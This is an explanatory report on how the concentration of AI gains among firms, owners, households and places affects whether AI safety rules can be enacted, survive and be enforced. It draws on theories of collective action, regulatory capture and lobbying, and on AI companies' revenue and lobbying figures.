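# How the Distribution of AI Gains Affects the Political Feasibility of Safety Regulation

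## Who gains from AI, and what it means for safety rules to be feasible

The gains from artificial intelligence are company profits, rising share prices, wages, tax revenue and cheaper or better services for consumers. They can go mostly to a few firms and their shareholders or spread across many people. This distribution may affect whether governments can pass, keep and enforce rules to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. People disagree even about whether spreading the gains more widely would help or hinder such rules.

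One prediction is that safety rules will be harder to adopt if the gains from AI are concentrated in a few firms, owners or places. The winners would have much to lose from regulation and the money to resist it, and a government that relies on their investment would hesitate to oppose them.

The opposite prediction is that concentrated gains make safety rules easier to pass. When a few companies grow very rich from a technology that many voters distrust, resentment builds and regulating the industry wins votes.

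Firms can resist regulation through structural power, which they have when the economy or the state depends on their investment. Officials then weigh their wishes even if the firms don't lobby. Backlash is organised or electoral opposition that the AI industry's own growth or conduct provokes. It needs salience, which is how much voters notice an issue and weigh it when they vote. It also depends on institutional trust, people's confidence that government, regulators and companies will act competently and fairly, because angry voters who expect nothing from regulators may not ask for more regulation. Resistance and backlash can operate at once, even on the same bill, so the useful question is usually which is stronger and under what conditions.

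Gains from AI can be concentrated in a few firms, households or places, or in capital rather than labour, and one kind of concentration does not imply another. Shareholders could receive nearly all the proceeds even if AI companies competed fiercely, while the gains from a single dominant company could be spread widely if every pension plan held its shares.

### Between firms

Which company gains most from AI in late 2026 depends on which of the usual measures is used: revenue, profit or market value. The table compares the chipmaker NVIDIA with the two leading independent AI laboratories, Anthropic (developer of the Claude models) and OpenAI (developer of ChatGPT). NVIDIA's figures come from the company itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took Anthropic's from its stock-market filing, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a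 quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collected press accounts of what OpenAI told investors.

| Company | Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | 20% | $77.5bn profit |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | $0.6bn loss |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10bn | almost 50% | $10.9bn loss (adjusted) |

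NVIDIA's operating profit for one quarter was almost three times the two laboratories' combined revenue. So far, profit has gone largely to the company that sells the chips, and much less to those that train the models. Dina points out that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. The laboratories do differ in profitability, with adjusted margins of 15% at Anthropic and minus 109% at OpenAI. Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

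Market value gives another ranking. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. That was more than Walmart and nearly as much as Meta, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Older technology groups such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are harder to place because they also earn money from search, software, retail and advertising, and outsiders can't say exactly how much of their value is due to AI.

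### Between capital and labour

The gains from AI are divided between owners, who receive profit and higher share prices, and workers, who receive pay. NVIDIA's accounts give a rough measure of this split at one company. In the quarter to October, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share repurchases and dividends, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which cover research, sales and administration, including salaries. This ratio can't be applied to a whole economy, because NVIDIA is an extreme case and other companies employ most of the people who manufacture its chips.

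In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) use a model to predict which workers will gain and which will lose, grouping them by their relation to AI, whatever their level of skill. Substitutable workers, such as customer-service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. Employers will not pay them more than the price of the AI that does the same job, so their wages fall as AI becomes more productive and its price drops, even while total output rises. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build the AI. Other employers have to match what AI companies offer them, and their pay rises faster than output. The pay of doctors and teachers, whom AI helps without replacing, rises in line with output.

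While this transition is under way, the equations imply a simple ratio between the complementary wage and the substitutable wage:

w_C / w_S = (Φ·A)^(1/α)

Here A is the productivity of AI production, α is the weight of complementary workers in building AI, and Φ is a constant that depends only on α. If α is one half, doubling A makes the ratio four times as large. The ratio does not depend on the number of workers of each kind, so retraining some coders as engineers would help the people who moved but would not reduce the ratio.

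These results are deduced from assumptions and don't show how far pay and employment have actually moved. The basic model also reveals little about owners, because it assumes perfect competition and treats labour as the only ultimate input. Wages therefore absorb all income, and all inequality is between workers. Jackson and Kanik introduce profit by assuming that a monopolist produces AI. The monopolist charges more, which slows the adoption of AI, so fewer substitutable workers are displaced and fewer complementary ones are hired. Total output is lower and wages are less unequal than under competition. More concentration between firms can therefore accompany less inequality between workers, which is a good reason to specify what is concentrated when discussing "concentration".

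### Between households

The part of AI's gains that takes the form of higher share prices goes to people who own shares. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of US households held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, while the poorer half held 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve figures in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The richest 10% hold 88% of the stocks that households own outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (2026).

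The top 1% of US households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share in records going back to 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Stock ownership is even more concentrated, so if AI's gains come through higher stock prices, they will tend to widen the gap unless something offsets them. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of US households' stocks, and that gain were spread in the same way as existing holdings, the average gain would be about $390,000 in the top 1% and about $90 in the bottom half, assuming about 130 million households in total.

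The Federal Reserve builds these accounts by combining quarterly national totals with a household survey that it runs every three years, according to the notes to St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The split between surveys is therefore partly an estimate, and small quarterly movements mean little. Leaving out retirement accounts also makes ownership look narrower than it is. Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that only 19.0% of US families owned stocks directly in 2025, fewer than in the previous survey, though the typical holding among them had risen 83% to $30,000. Many more own stocks through funds. Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026) describes how index funds and 401(k) plans, the workplace retirement accounts common in the United States, may in time give ordinary savers a small stake in Anthropic.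 None of these figures includes what people gain from using AI, which may be the only gain for someone who uses a free chatbot and owns no shares.

### Between places

Spending on data centres, which house the chips that run AI models, is the natural measure here. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, enough to make AI an engine of US growth (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

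National totals do not show which towns receive the money. Northern Virginia has long had the world's largest cluster of data centres, and developers have since looked for land and electricity elsewhere, including in Texas. A town that hosts a data centre gets construction work and property tax, and perhaps a strained power supply, while the profits go to shareholders who mostly live elsewhere. Location matters politically in its own right because legislators represent places. A senator whose state has data centres but few wealthy shareholders may see a local benefit even when household figures show hardly any.

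### Profit that has not arrived yet

Much of the gain at the AI laboratories is a forecast of future profits, and Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, shows how uncertain that forecast is. The shares opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which for a while valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fall from the day's high erased roughly $300 billion, about nine times Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue over the first nine months of the year, as buyers and sellers revised their guesses about profits many years away.

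The reported losses need to be read with the same caution. Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Nolan explains that most of the third-quarter net loss came from the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so part of the loss grew because investors thought more highly of the company. OpenAI's losses, by contrast, arise because its costs far exceed its sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before, and that talk of a bubble followed. If the forecasts prove wrong, much of what now counts as concentrated gain will disappear.

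Companies without profits can still spend on politics, because investors will give them cash in exchange for a claim on future profits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, and it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Once any restrictions on sale have lapsed, founders, employees and early backers can also raise money by selling their shares or borrowing against them. They may then give to a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

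Expected profits also give a company's owners more to gain or lose from regulation. Economists use the word rent for profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and owners can afford to spend money on politics to defend it. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and a proposed rule would cut its expected future profits by 1%, its shareholders would lose about $15 billion as soon as the market believed the rule would pass. Spending $100 million against the rule would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of passage by more than about 0.7 percentage points. All these numbers except the valuation are invented, but they show why a loss-making company can have a large political budget, and why that budget could shrink quickly if share prices fell. The company may also support a rule, because some rules hurt a firm's rivals more than they hurt the firm.

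### What counts as safety regulation

Safety regulation here means binding rules intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as requirements to test models, report incidents or hold back a release. For example, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the large-scale risks they find. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state. The definition does not include companies' voluntary promises, because nobody can enforce them.

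Taxes on AI profits, job protections and limits on data centres are often called "regulating AI", but a legislature could adopt all of them without requiring any model to be tested. A tax on AI profits changes who gets the money. Job protection, such as a limit on replacing staff with software, changes who keeps working, and a limit on data centres changes where companies build or how much power they draw. Any of these policies might slow AI development and so reduce some risks. Jackson and Kanik note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that dealing with AI's economic effects will involve taxes, perhaps on AI companies specifically. His remark is evidence about the politics of redistribution, not support for a testing law. Public anger shouldn't be counted as support for one either, because voters who are furious about electricity bills may get a moratorium on data centres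 and demand nothing more.

### Enactment, durability and enforcement

Political feasibility is the chance that a rule is enacted, survives and has effect in practice. Enactment means passing a law or having an authorised agency adopt a binding rule. Durability means that the rule is not later repealed or weakened. In the United States, a state AI law must also survive preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides it even if the state legislature leaves it unchanged. Enforcement requires a regulator with the staff, technical access and will to find and penalise violations.

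The three multiply:

P(feasible) = P(enacted) × P(survives, if enacted) × P(enforced, if it survives)

A bill with a 50% chance of passing, a 60% chance of surviving after that, and a 60% chance of real enforcement has an 18% chance of clearing all three stages. Counting the laws that pass will therefore overstate how much regulation is feasible, perhaps by a lot. The stages also require different kinds of political strength. A burst of public attention may be enough to pass a bill, but enforcement continues for years in offices that few voters watch.

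A law can also pass, last and be fully enforced yet do little for safety. One reason is regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that AI is prone to capture because lawmakers facing public anxiety lack expertise, turn to the leading firms for advice, and end up with safeguards that double as barriers to smaller competitors. This argument is about incentives, and a large company's approval of a bill does not prove capture in a given case. A company may support a testing requirement because it already runs the tests, and the requirement may still protect the public. Proof requires evidence that the industry's influence moved the rule's terms, or the regulator's conduct, away from what public safety called for.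 Killing a bill outright is a defeat at enactment rather than capture, because no rule is left to influence.

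## Why a few large winners organise better than many small losers

A safety rule protects people whether or not they helped to pass it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding gets worse as a group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks and any one contribution makes less difference.

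Firms have the same problem. Defeating a costly rule helps every firm in the industry, including those that did not help pay to fight it. But a small group may contain one member with enough at stake to justify paying for the whole campaign, and then the group gets what it wants even if everybody else free-rides. Olson called such a group "privileged". Large groups usually need some other way to get members to contribute, such as compulsory dues or a benefit that only members receive. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory to technology law and expects voters' scattered interests to lose out to the narrow interest of a regulated industry.

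### A worked example

Suppose a proposed testing rule would cost the AI industry $6 billion a year and be worth $100 a year to each of 120 million households. The total benefit is $12 billion a year, twice the cost. Suppose also a $20 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. These numbers are illustrative and cover only one year of the rule's effects.

| Who is deciding | Annual stake in the rule | Value of one percentage point | Worth paying $20m alone? |
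|---|---|---|---|
| A firm bearing half the cost | $3bn | $30m | Yes |
| One of 500 equal firms | $12m | $120,000 | No |
| One household | $100 | $1 | No |

One point is worth $60 million to the industry, so any firm with more than a third of that at stake would gain by funding the $20 million campaign alone. The 500 small firms together have the same $60 million at stake and could fund the campaign with $40,000 each, but each would gain more if the other 499 paid.

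Households together have the most to gain. One point is worth $120 million to them, and matching the industry's $20 million would take about 17 cents from each. But if influence is proportional to money, a household's 17 cents raises its own expected gain by less than a millionth of a cent, and collecting the 17 cents costs more than it brings in. An advocacy group can overcome this if a few rich donors care enough to pay for everybody. Those donors would make it another case of Olson's privileged group, this time supporting the rule.

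The campaign may also attract press coverage. If that coverage wins back half a point for the rule, the campaign's net effect is worth only $15 million to the large firm, which would lose money by spending $20 million on the campaign alone. The net effect is still worth $30 million to the industry as a whole, though. Two firms that each bear half the cost of the rule could split the cost of the campaign and each come out $5 million ahead, provided that they trust each other to pay.

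### What industries obtain, and why they do not get everything

George Stigler applied the argument about groups to government regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A state can help an industry by keeping out competitors, controlling prices and handing out subsidies, and politicians need the votes and money that an organised industry can provide. Stigler treated regulation as having a supply and a demand, and concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mostly works in their favour. He accepted that some rules clearly burden the industry, but thought these were exceptions.

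Dickinson concludes from this that if Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm and the law of fraud. But organised firms can also lobby for there to be no statute. Stigler's theory gives as much reason to be suspicious when an industry has lobbied to prevent a statute as when it supports one.

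Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why the industry does not get everything it wants. Peltzman imagined a politician whose support rises with the industry's profit and falls with the price consumers pay. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from the industry. Close to the price a monopolist would choose, a further increase adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys consumers, so the politician settles on a lower price.

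The same reasoning applies to how strict a safety rule is. Scrapping a cheap safeguard saves firms little and leaves politicians open to blame if something goes wrong, whereas scrapping an expensive one may save firms billions. One would therefore expect politicians to keep cheap safeguards and scrap expensive ones. California's SB 53, which requires firms to publish safety information and report incidents, fits that pattern, although a single law is weak evidence.

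Peltzman also predicted that regulation would favour consumers more in booms and producers more in slumps, because politicians share out part of any windfall. If so, a surge in AI profits should make somewhat stricter rules possible. But Olson predicted that larger stakes would produce a better-funded defence, which would make such rules harder to pass. Which effect is larger depends on how much support politicians lose by siding with the industry, which the theory does not specify.

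### AI safety rules in Wilson's grid

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many get the benefits. The grid uses his names for the four categories, with AI examples added as illustrations.

| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Few people pay | Interest-group politics: AI companies must pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must test their most capable models before release |
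| Many people pay | Client politics: a licence that shuts newcomers out and lets established developers charge more | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a public institute that studies AI risks |

Most safety rules belong under entrepreneurial politics. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a small number of firms build frontier systems, the most capable ones. Ball argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for safeguards such as checking training data for security weaknesses and watching for illicit requests. A few firms therefore bear the cost, and they know exactly what they will pay. The benefit, a lower chance of a serious accident or attack, goes to people who will never learn which disaster the rule prevented.

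Wilson thought such laws could pass. The US Congress passed car-safety and clean-air laws in the 1960s and 1970s over the objections of very large industries. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who use a scandal or crisis to rouse an inattentive public and put the industry on the defensive. If AI follows that pattern, safety bills will fail for long stretches, and then several may pass quickly.

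A rule's place in the grid can change with its wording. If only the largest developers can afford a testing requirement, it protects them from competitors at their customers' expense, and the politics become more like those Stigler described. Firms may also pass the cost of an ordinary testing rule on to millions of customers. Costs and benefits are then both diffuse, and no one has much reason to fight over the rule. Federal preemption of state safety laws is closer to client politics, since a few developers save a great deal and the public loses a protection it may not have noticed.

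Concentration has one practical advantage for regulators. Ball argues that because there are so few frontier developers, governments can follow what they are doing without a massive increase in government capacity. A rule covering five firms is probably much easier to enforce than one covering five thousand, though it may be harder to enact.

### How much a politician's favour costs

Olson and Wilson explain who organises. They do not say how far an organised group can move policy, and for that economists commonly use a model from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in a journal in 1994. Its subject is trade policy. Industries offer politicians contributions in return for protection from imports, and the politicians care about both the contributions and the welfare of voters. In the notation of Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical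 test of the model, the government maximises:

G = β·W + (1 − β)·ΣCᵢ

W is the welfare of the whole population, which consists of wages, profits, tariff revenue and what consumers gain from buying goods for less than they were willing to pay. Cᵢ is the contribution from organised group i. The weight β ranges from 0, for a government that cares only about contributions, to 1, for one that cares only about welfare. Each lobby maximises Wᵢ − Cᵢ, its members' welfare minus what it pays.

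Grossman and Helpman have each lobby offer a schedule of payments, one sum for each policy that the government might choose. Goldberg and Maggi reach the same policy through simple bargaining, in which the government and the lobbies choose whatever maximises their joint surplus:

β·W + (1 − β)·ΣWᵢ, summed over organised groups only

The contributions cancel out because they only move money between the parties to the bargain. A dollar lost by an unorganised person has a weight of β, while a dollar lost by a lobby member is counted twice, once at β and again at 1 − β, for a total weight of 1. In this model, money distorts policy only because some people are organised and others are not. If everybody belonged to a lobby, every dollar would have the same weight and the government would choose the policy that is best for the population.

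Goldberg and Maggi estimated β from US non-tariff barriers to imports in 1983 and got about 0.98. In the working-paper version, they put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. They called the result surprising, and it counts against the view that lobbies simply buy policy. If the firms affected by the testing rule above are organised and the households are not, the rule's score is 0.98 × $12 billion minus $6 billion, or $5.76 billion, so the government adopts it. With these stakes, the industry could stop the rule only if β were below one half.

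The 0.98 estimate may not apply directly to AI. It comes from one year of data on one kind of policy, and Goldberg and Maggi had to measure barriers by the share of products they covered, which is a rough guide to how restrictive they were. More importantly, governments know fairly well what an import barrier does, but people disagree enormously about what an AI safety rule is worth. If the industry uses that disagreement to persuade politicians that the rule is worth $50 to a household instead of $100, the score becomes 0.98 × $6 billion minus $6 billion, which is slightly below zero, and even an almost entirely public-spirited government rejects the rule. This kind of lobbying changes the government's estimate of W and requires no contributions.

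### From money to power and back

The models so far treat the industry's structure as fixed. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that political influence also changes that structure. Firms with market power can influence politics more easily, partly because officials can rely on their promises. Where bribery is illegal, a firm can still hint to an official at a well-paid job in a few years, but the official has little reason to trust the hint if the firm may not exist by then. Zingales gives the example of the height of the financial crisis, when an offer from Citigroup was not very credible and JPMorgan Chase looked far more likely to last.

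Such firms also need influence more. High profits that come from being first or from luck are a tempting target for angry voters and rival lobbies. Such a firm spends money on political protection, the protection preserves or increases its profits, and the profits pay for more protection. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family of Florence. The East India Company is the most extreme case in the essay. It was founded in 1600 with a trading monopoly meant to last 15 years, but it kept part of that monopoly until 1833 through lobbying, bribery and loans to the British Treasury.

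The argument about jobs seems to fit AI unusually well. Zingales lists a firm's control over the market for a specialised skill as a source of influence, using nuclear engineers as the example. Few employers need people who can evaluate a frontier model, and a regulator would have to hire from the same small pool. Such influence can also weaken a law long after it passes. Zingales cites research by Lambert, which found that regulators were about 45% less likely to start enforcement action against US banks that lobbied.

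But the circle has broken before. Zingales notes that the United States banned direct corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914, separated commercial from investment banking in 1933 and broke up pyramids of utility companies from 1935. Congress could hardly have passed these laws if business had controlled politics as tightly as the word "circle" suggests. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that presidential campaigns of the 1880s and 1890s cost about three times as much, relative to national income, as typical campaigns since. Zingales lists the media, the courts, campaign-finance law and prevailing ideology among the factors that determine whether money can be turned into power, and none of these depends on industry concentration alone.

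### Why do firms spend so little?

If political influence brings such high returns, firms should spend far more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that it persisted. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to US candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. By one estimate, $192,000 of contributions in 1985 saved a sugar subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

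In an ordinary market, returns like these would attract more money until they fell. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee, a fund through which a company's managers give to candidates. Only 4% of such committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think firms give little to politicians because they get little in return. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support. They also analysed House votes from 1978 to 1994 using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores, which rate members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote with business. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. When they tracked the same legislators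 over time, changes in contributions made no detectable difference to the scores.

On their account, most political giving resembles giving to charity. Some 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 in the 2000 election, and few can have expected a personal return. A company that wants a favour has little leverage over candidates who can raise so much from small donors.

One reply is that contributions are the wrong measure because interest groups spend far more on lobbying. Ansolabehere and colleagues themselves report that these groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what they gave through political action committees. Counting lobbying only partly resolves the puzzle, since even lobbying budgets can be small relative to revenue. Zingales reports that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue.

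Zingales argues that firms don't need to spend much because the public is so badly organised that a small effort usually beats it. Similarly, in bargaining models in the style of Grossman and Helpman, a lobby with no organised opponent has to pay only enough to overcome the politician's reluctance, however much the policy is worth to the lobby. Zingales adds that a powerful firm may hardly need to pay at all. Officials know that business can refuse to hire them when they leave office, and if that threat works, nobody sees it carried out.

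These arguments may well be right, but if heavy spending shows that an industry is powerful and light spending shows that it is too powerful to need to spend, then spending can't be used to measure power. Zingales accepts this and proposes to judge by outcomes, citing the repeated extension of US copyright just as Disney's rights in Mickey Mouse were about to expire. The case is telling, but Zingales chose it because it is outrageous, and examples of an industry's victories don't show how often it loses.

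Studies of recorded votes also miss bills that died in committee and clauses that a friendly legislator removed before the vote, which is where one would expect quiet influence to work. The data of Ansolabehere and colleagues end in 2000, before super PACs existed. Their explanation assumes that small donors supply most of the money, and a handful of AI investors writing very large cheques would undermine that assumption.

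Free riding is another possible explanation for why political spending is generally low, and it is testable. The 500 equal firms in the example spend nothing even though $60 million is at stake, because no firm will pay for the others. If this explanation is right, political spending should rise when an industry has fewer separate firms.

### What happens to lobbying after a merger

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) followed from 1999 to 2017 about 15,000 US companies that report to the securities regulator. They grouped firms that would eventually merge and added up their lobbying even for the years before the merger. Otherwise, a company that bought a rival and took on its lobbyists would show higher spending even if the two firms' total had not risen. Every comparison also adjusts for the group's total revenue.

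The factors that lead firms to merge might also lead them to lobby. Cowgill and colleagues addressed this in two ways. First, they compared spending before and after each merger, allowing for industry trends and each firm's habits over the election cycle. Second, because mergers come in waves across the economy, they looked at firms whose industries made them more exposed to a wave.

Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, or 15% to 35% of what merging firms typically spent. The effect was stronger for large firms and for mergers within an industry. Trade associations also lobbied more. The researchers found little sign that spending rose in the six months before a merger, as it would if firms were mainly lobbying for approval. They also found no sign on investor calls that merged firms faced greater political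 risk.

Cowgill and colleagues add to Olson's explanation. When competing firms win a favourable rule, they undercut one another, and customers get part of the gain. Let S stand for how profitable demand is, which favourable regulation raises. In the simplest model, industry profit is 2S²/9 when two firms compete and S²/4 when they merge. A small increase in S therefore raises profit at a rate of 4S/9 for the pair and S/2 for the merged firm. The merged firm gains one-eighth more, so it lobbies harder, even if the two separate firms have no difficulty cooperating on lobbying. A 2021 draft of the paper emphasised cooperation instead, describing lobbying as a public good that incumbents undersupply until they merge. The spending figures fit both explanations.

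The model concerns rules that favour incumbents, but safety rules usually cost them money. The algebra still holds if the cost falls equally on every firm, because the cost lowers S and a merged firm gains more from avoiding it. It doesn't hold when a rule helps one firm and hurts another. If two AI developers on opposite sides of a bill merge, they stop lobbying against each other and total lobbying may fall, as Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge.

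The link from concentration to lobbying therefore has decent support, but the effect is modest and its consequences are unknown. Cowgill and colleagues call their results far from conclusive, and they did not trace which policies the extra money went towards or whether it changed any of them. They also cite McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), who found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The merger study separated growth in size from growth in market power, but an AI company that becomes dominant by outgrowing its rivals gains both at once.

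The finding that may matter most for AI is that mergers made firms more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team. The chance rose by about 1.5 percentage points in the before-and-after comparison and by about 7 points in the analysis of merger waves. Although 84% of the groups did not lobby at any time in the period, those that had set up a team went on to lobby in 87% of the remaining half-years. An AI company that uses a high share price to fund a lobbying team during a boom could therefore easily keep lobbying after the price falls.

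## How AI companies lobby, and what lobbying achieves

The leading AI laboratories began lobbying only recently. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, its first year of doing so, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Anthropic began in March 2024. A company can employ its own lobbyists, hire an outside firm, or work through a trade group. A trade group speaks for many members, so no single company has to put its name to an unpopular position. In the United States, companies and lobbying firms that meet the legal thresholds must report their federal lobbying to Congress every quarter.

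### What companies report spending

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from those reports. The 2025 figures are as reported in Axios' quarterly articles *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures are as reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except NVIDIA's second-quarter figure, which is from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. A dash marks a quarter for which the sources have no separate figure.

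| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | – | 2.0 | 2.4 | – | 2.7 |
| NVIDIA | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

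Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Counts of the combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts it at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts it at nearly $6 million and reports a record quarter for each company. The lower figure is more consistent with the table, which shows $4.4 million for the second quarter, whereas POGO's growth rate implies $6.1 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to the companies' own reports, which already include them. Both counts show a steep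 rise within three months.

The older companies still spend far more. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Tech companies together spent $109 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). But most of the growth in spending comes from the laboratories. Issue One counted $41.8 million from 11 companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, $3.7 million more than a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about $3.3 million of that increase.

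Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI had 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 of them and Meta had 86. The six companies had 307 in the previous quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet alone added 23, more than the total increase of 17. In the second quarter, 31 of the lobbyists worked at outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies.

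These companies spend very little on lobbying relative to their revenue. The growth rates given earlier imply that Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $6.7 billion. Each therefore spent just under 0.02% of its revenue on federal lobbying, and NVIDIA spent about 0.001%. Money does not limit the two laboratories' lobbying, since either could multiply its budget by ten and still spend less than 0.2% of its revenue.

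### What the disclosures leave out

US filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists export controls, energy, military procurement and "acceptable use policy", the last of which is the central issue in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and encryption as well as AI. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the spending in the table went to lobbying on safety rules, or how much of it supported or opposed them, since some companies lobby for such rules.

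Totals for "AI lobbying" have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Its analysts searched filings for keywords that included "robotics" and "internet of things", and counted the whole fee even when a filing covered several subjects. The estimate leaves out reports that companies file for their own staff. It also includes opponents of the industry, such as the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, which wants AI companies to respect copyright and paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

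Federal lobbying disclosures leave out much of the industry's political activity. Lobbying of state governments falls under separate state rules, an important gap because states have passed most of the binding US rules on AI. Spending on advertising, public relations and strategic advice also goes mostly undisclosed. For example, the defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for AI messaging, but the fees are not public because Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Election spending is larger and is reported in different filings. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

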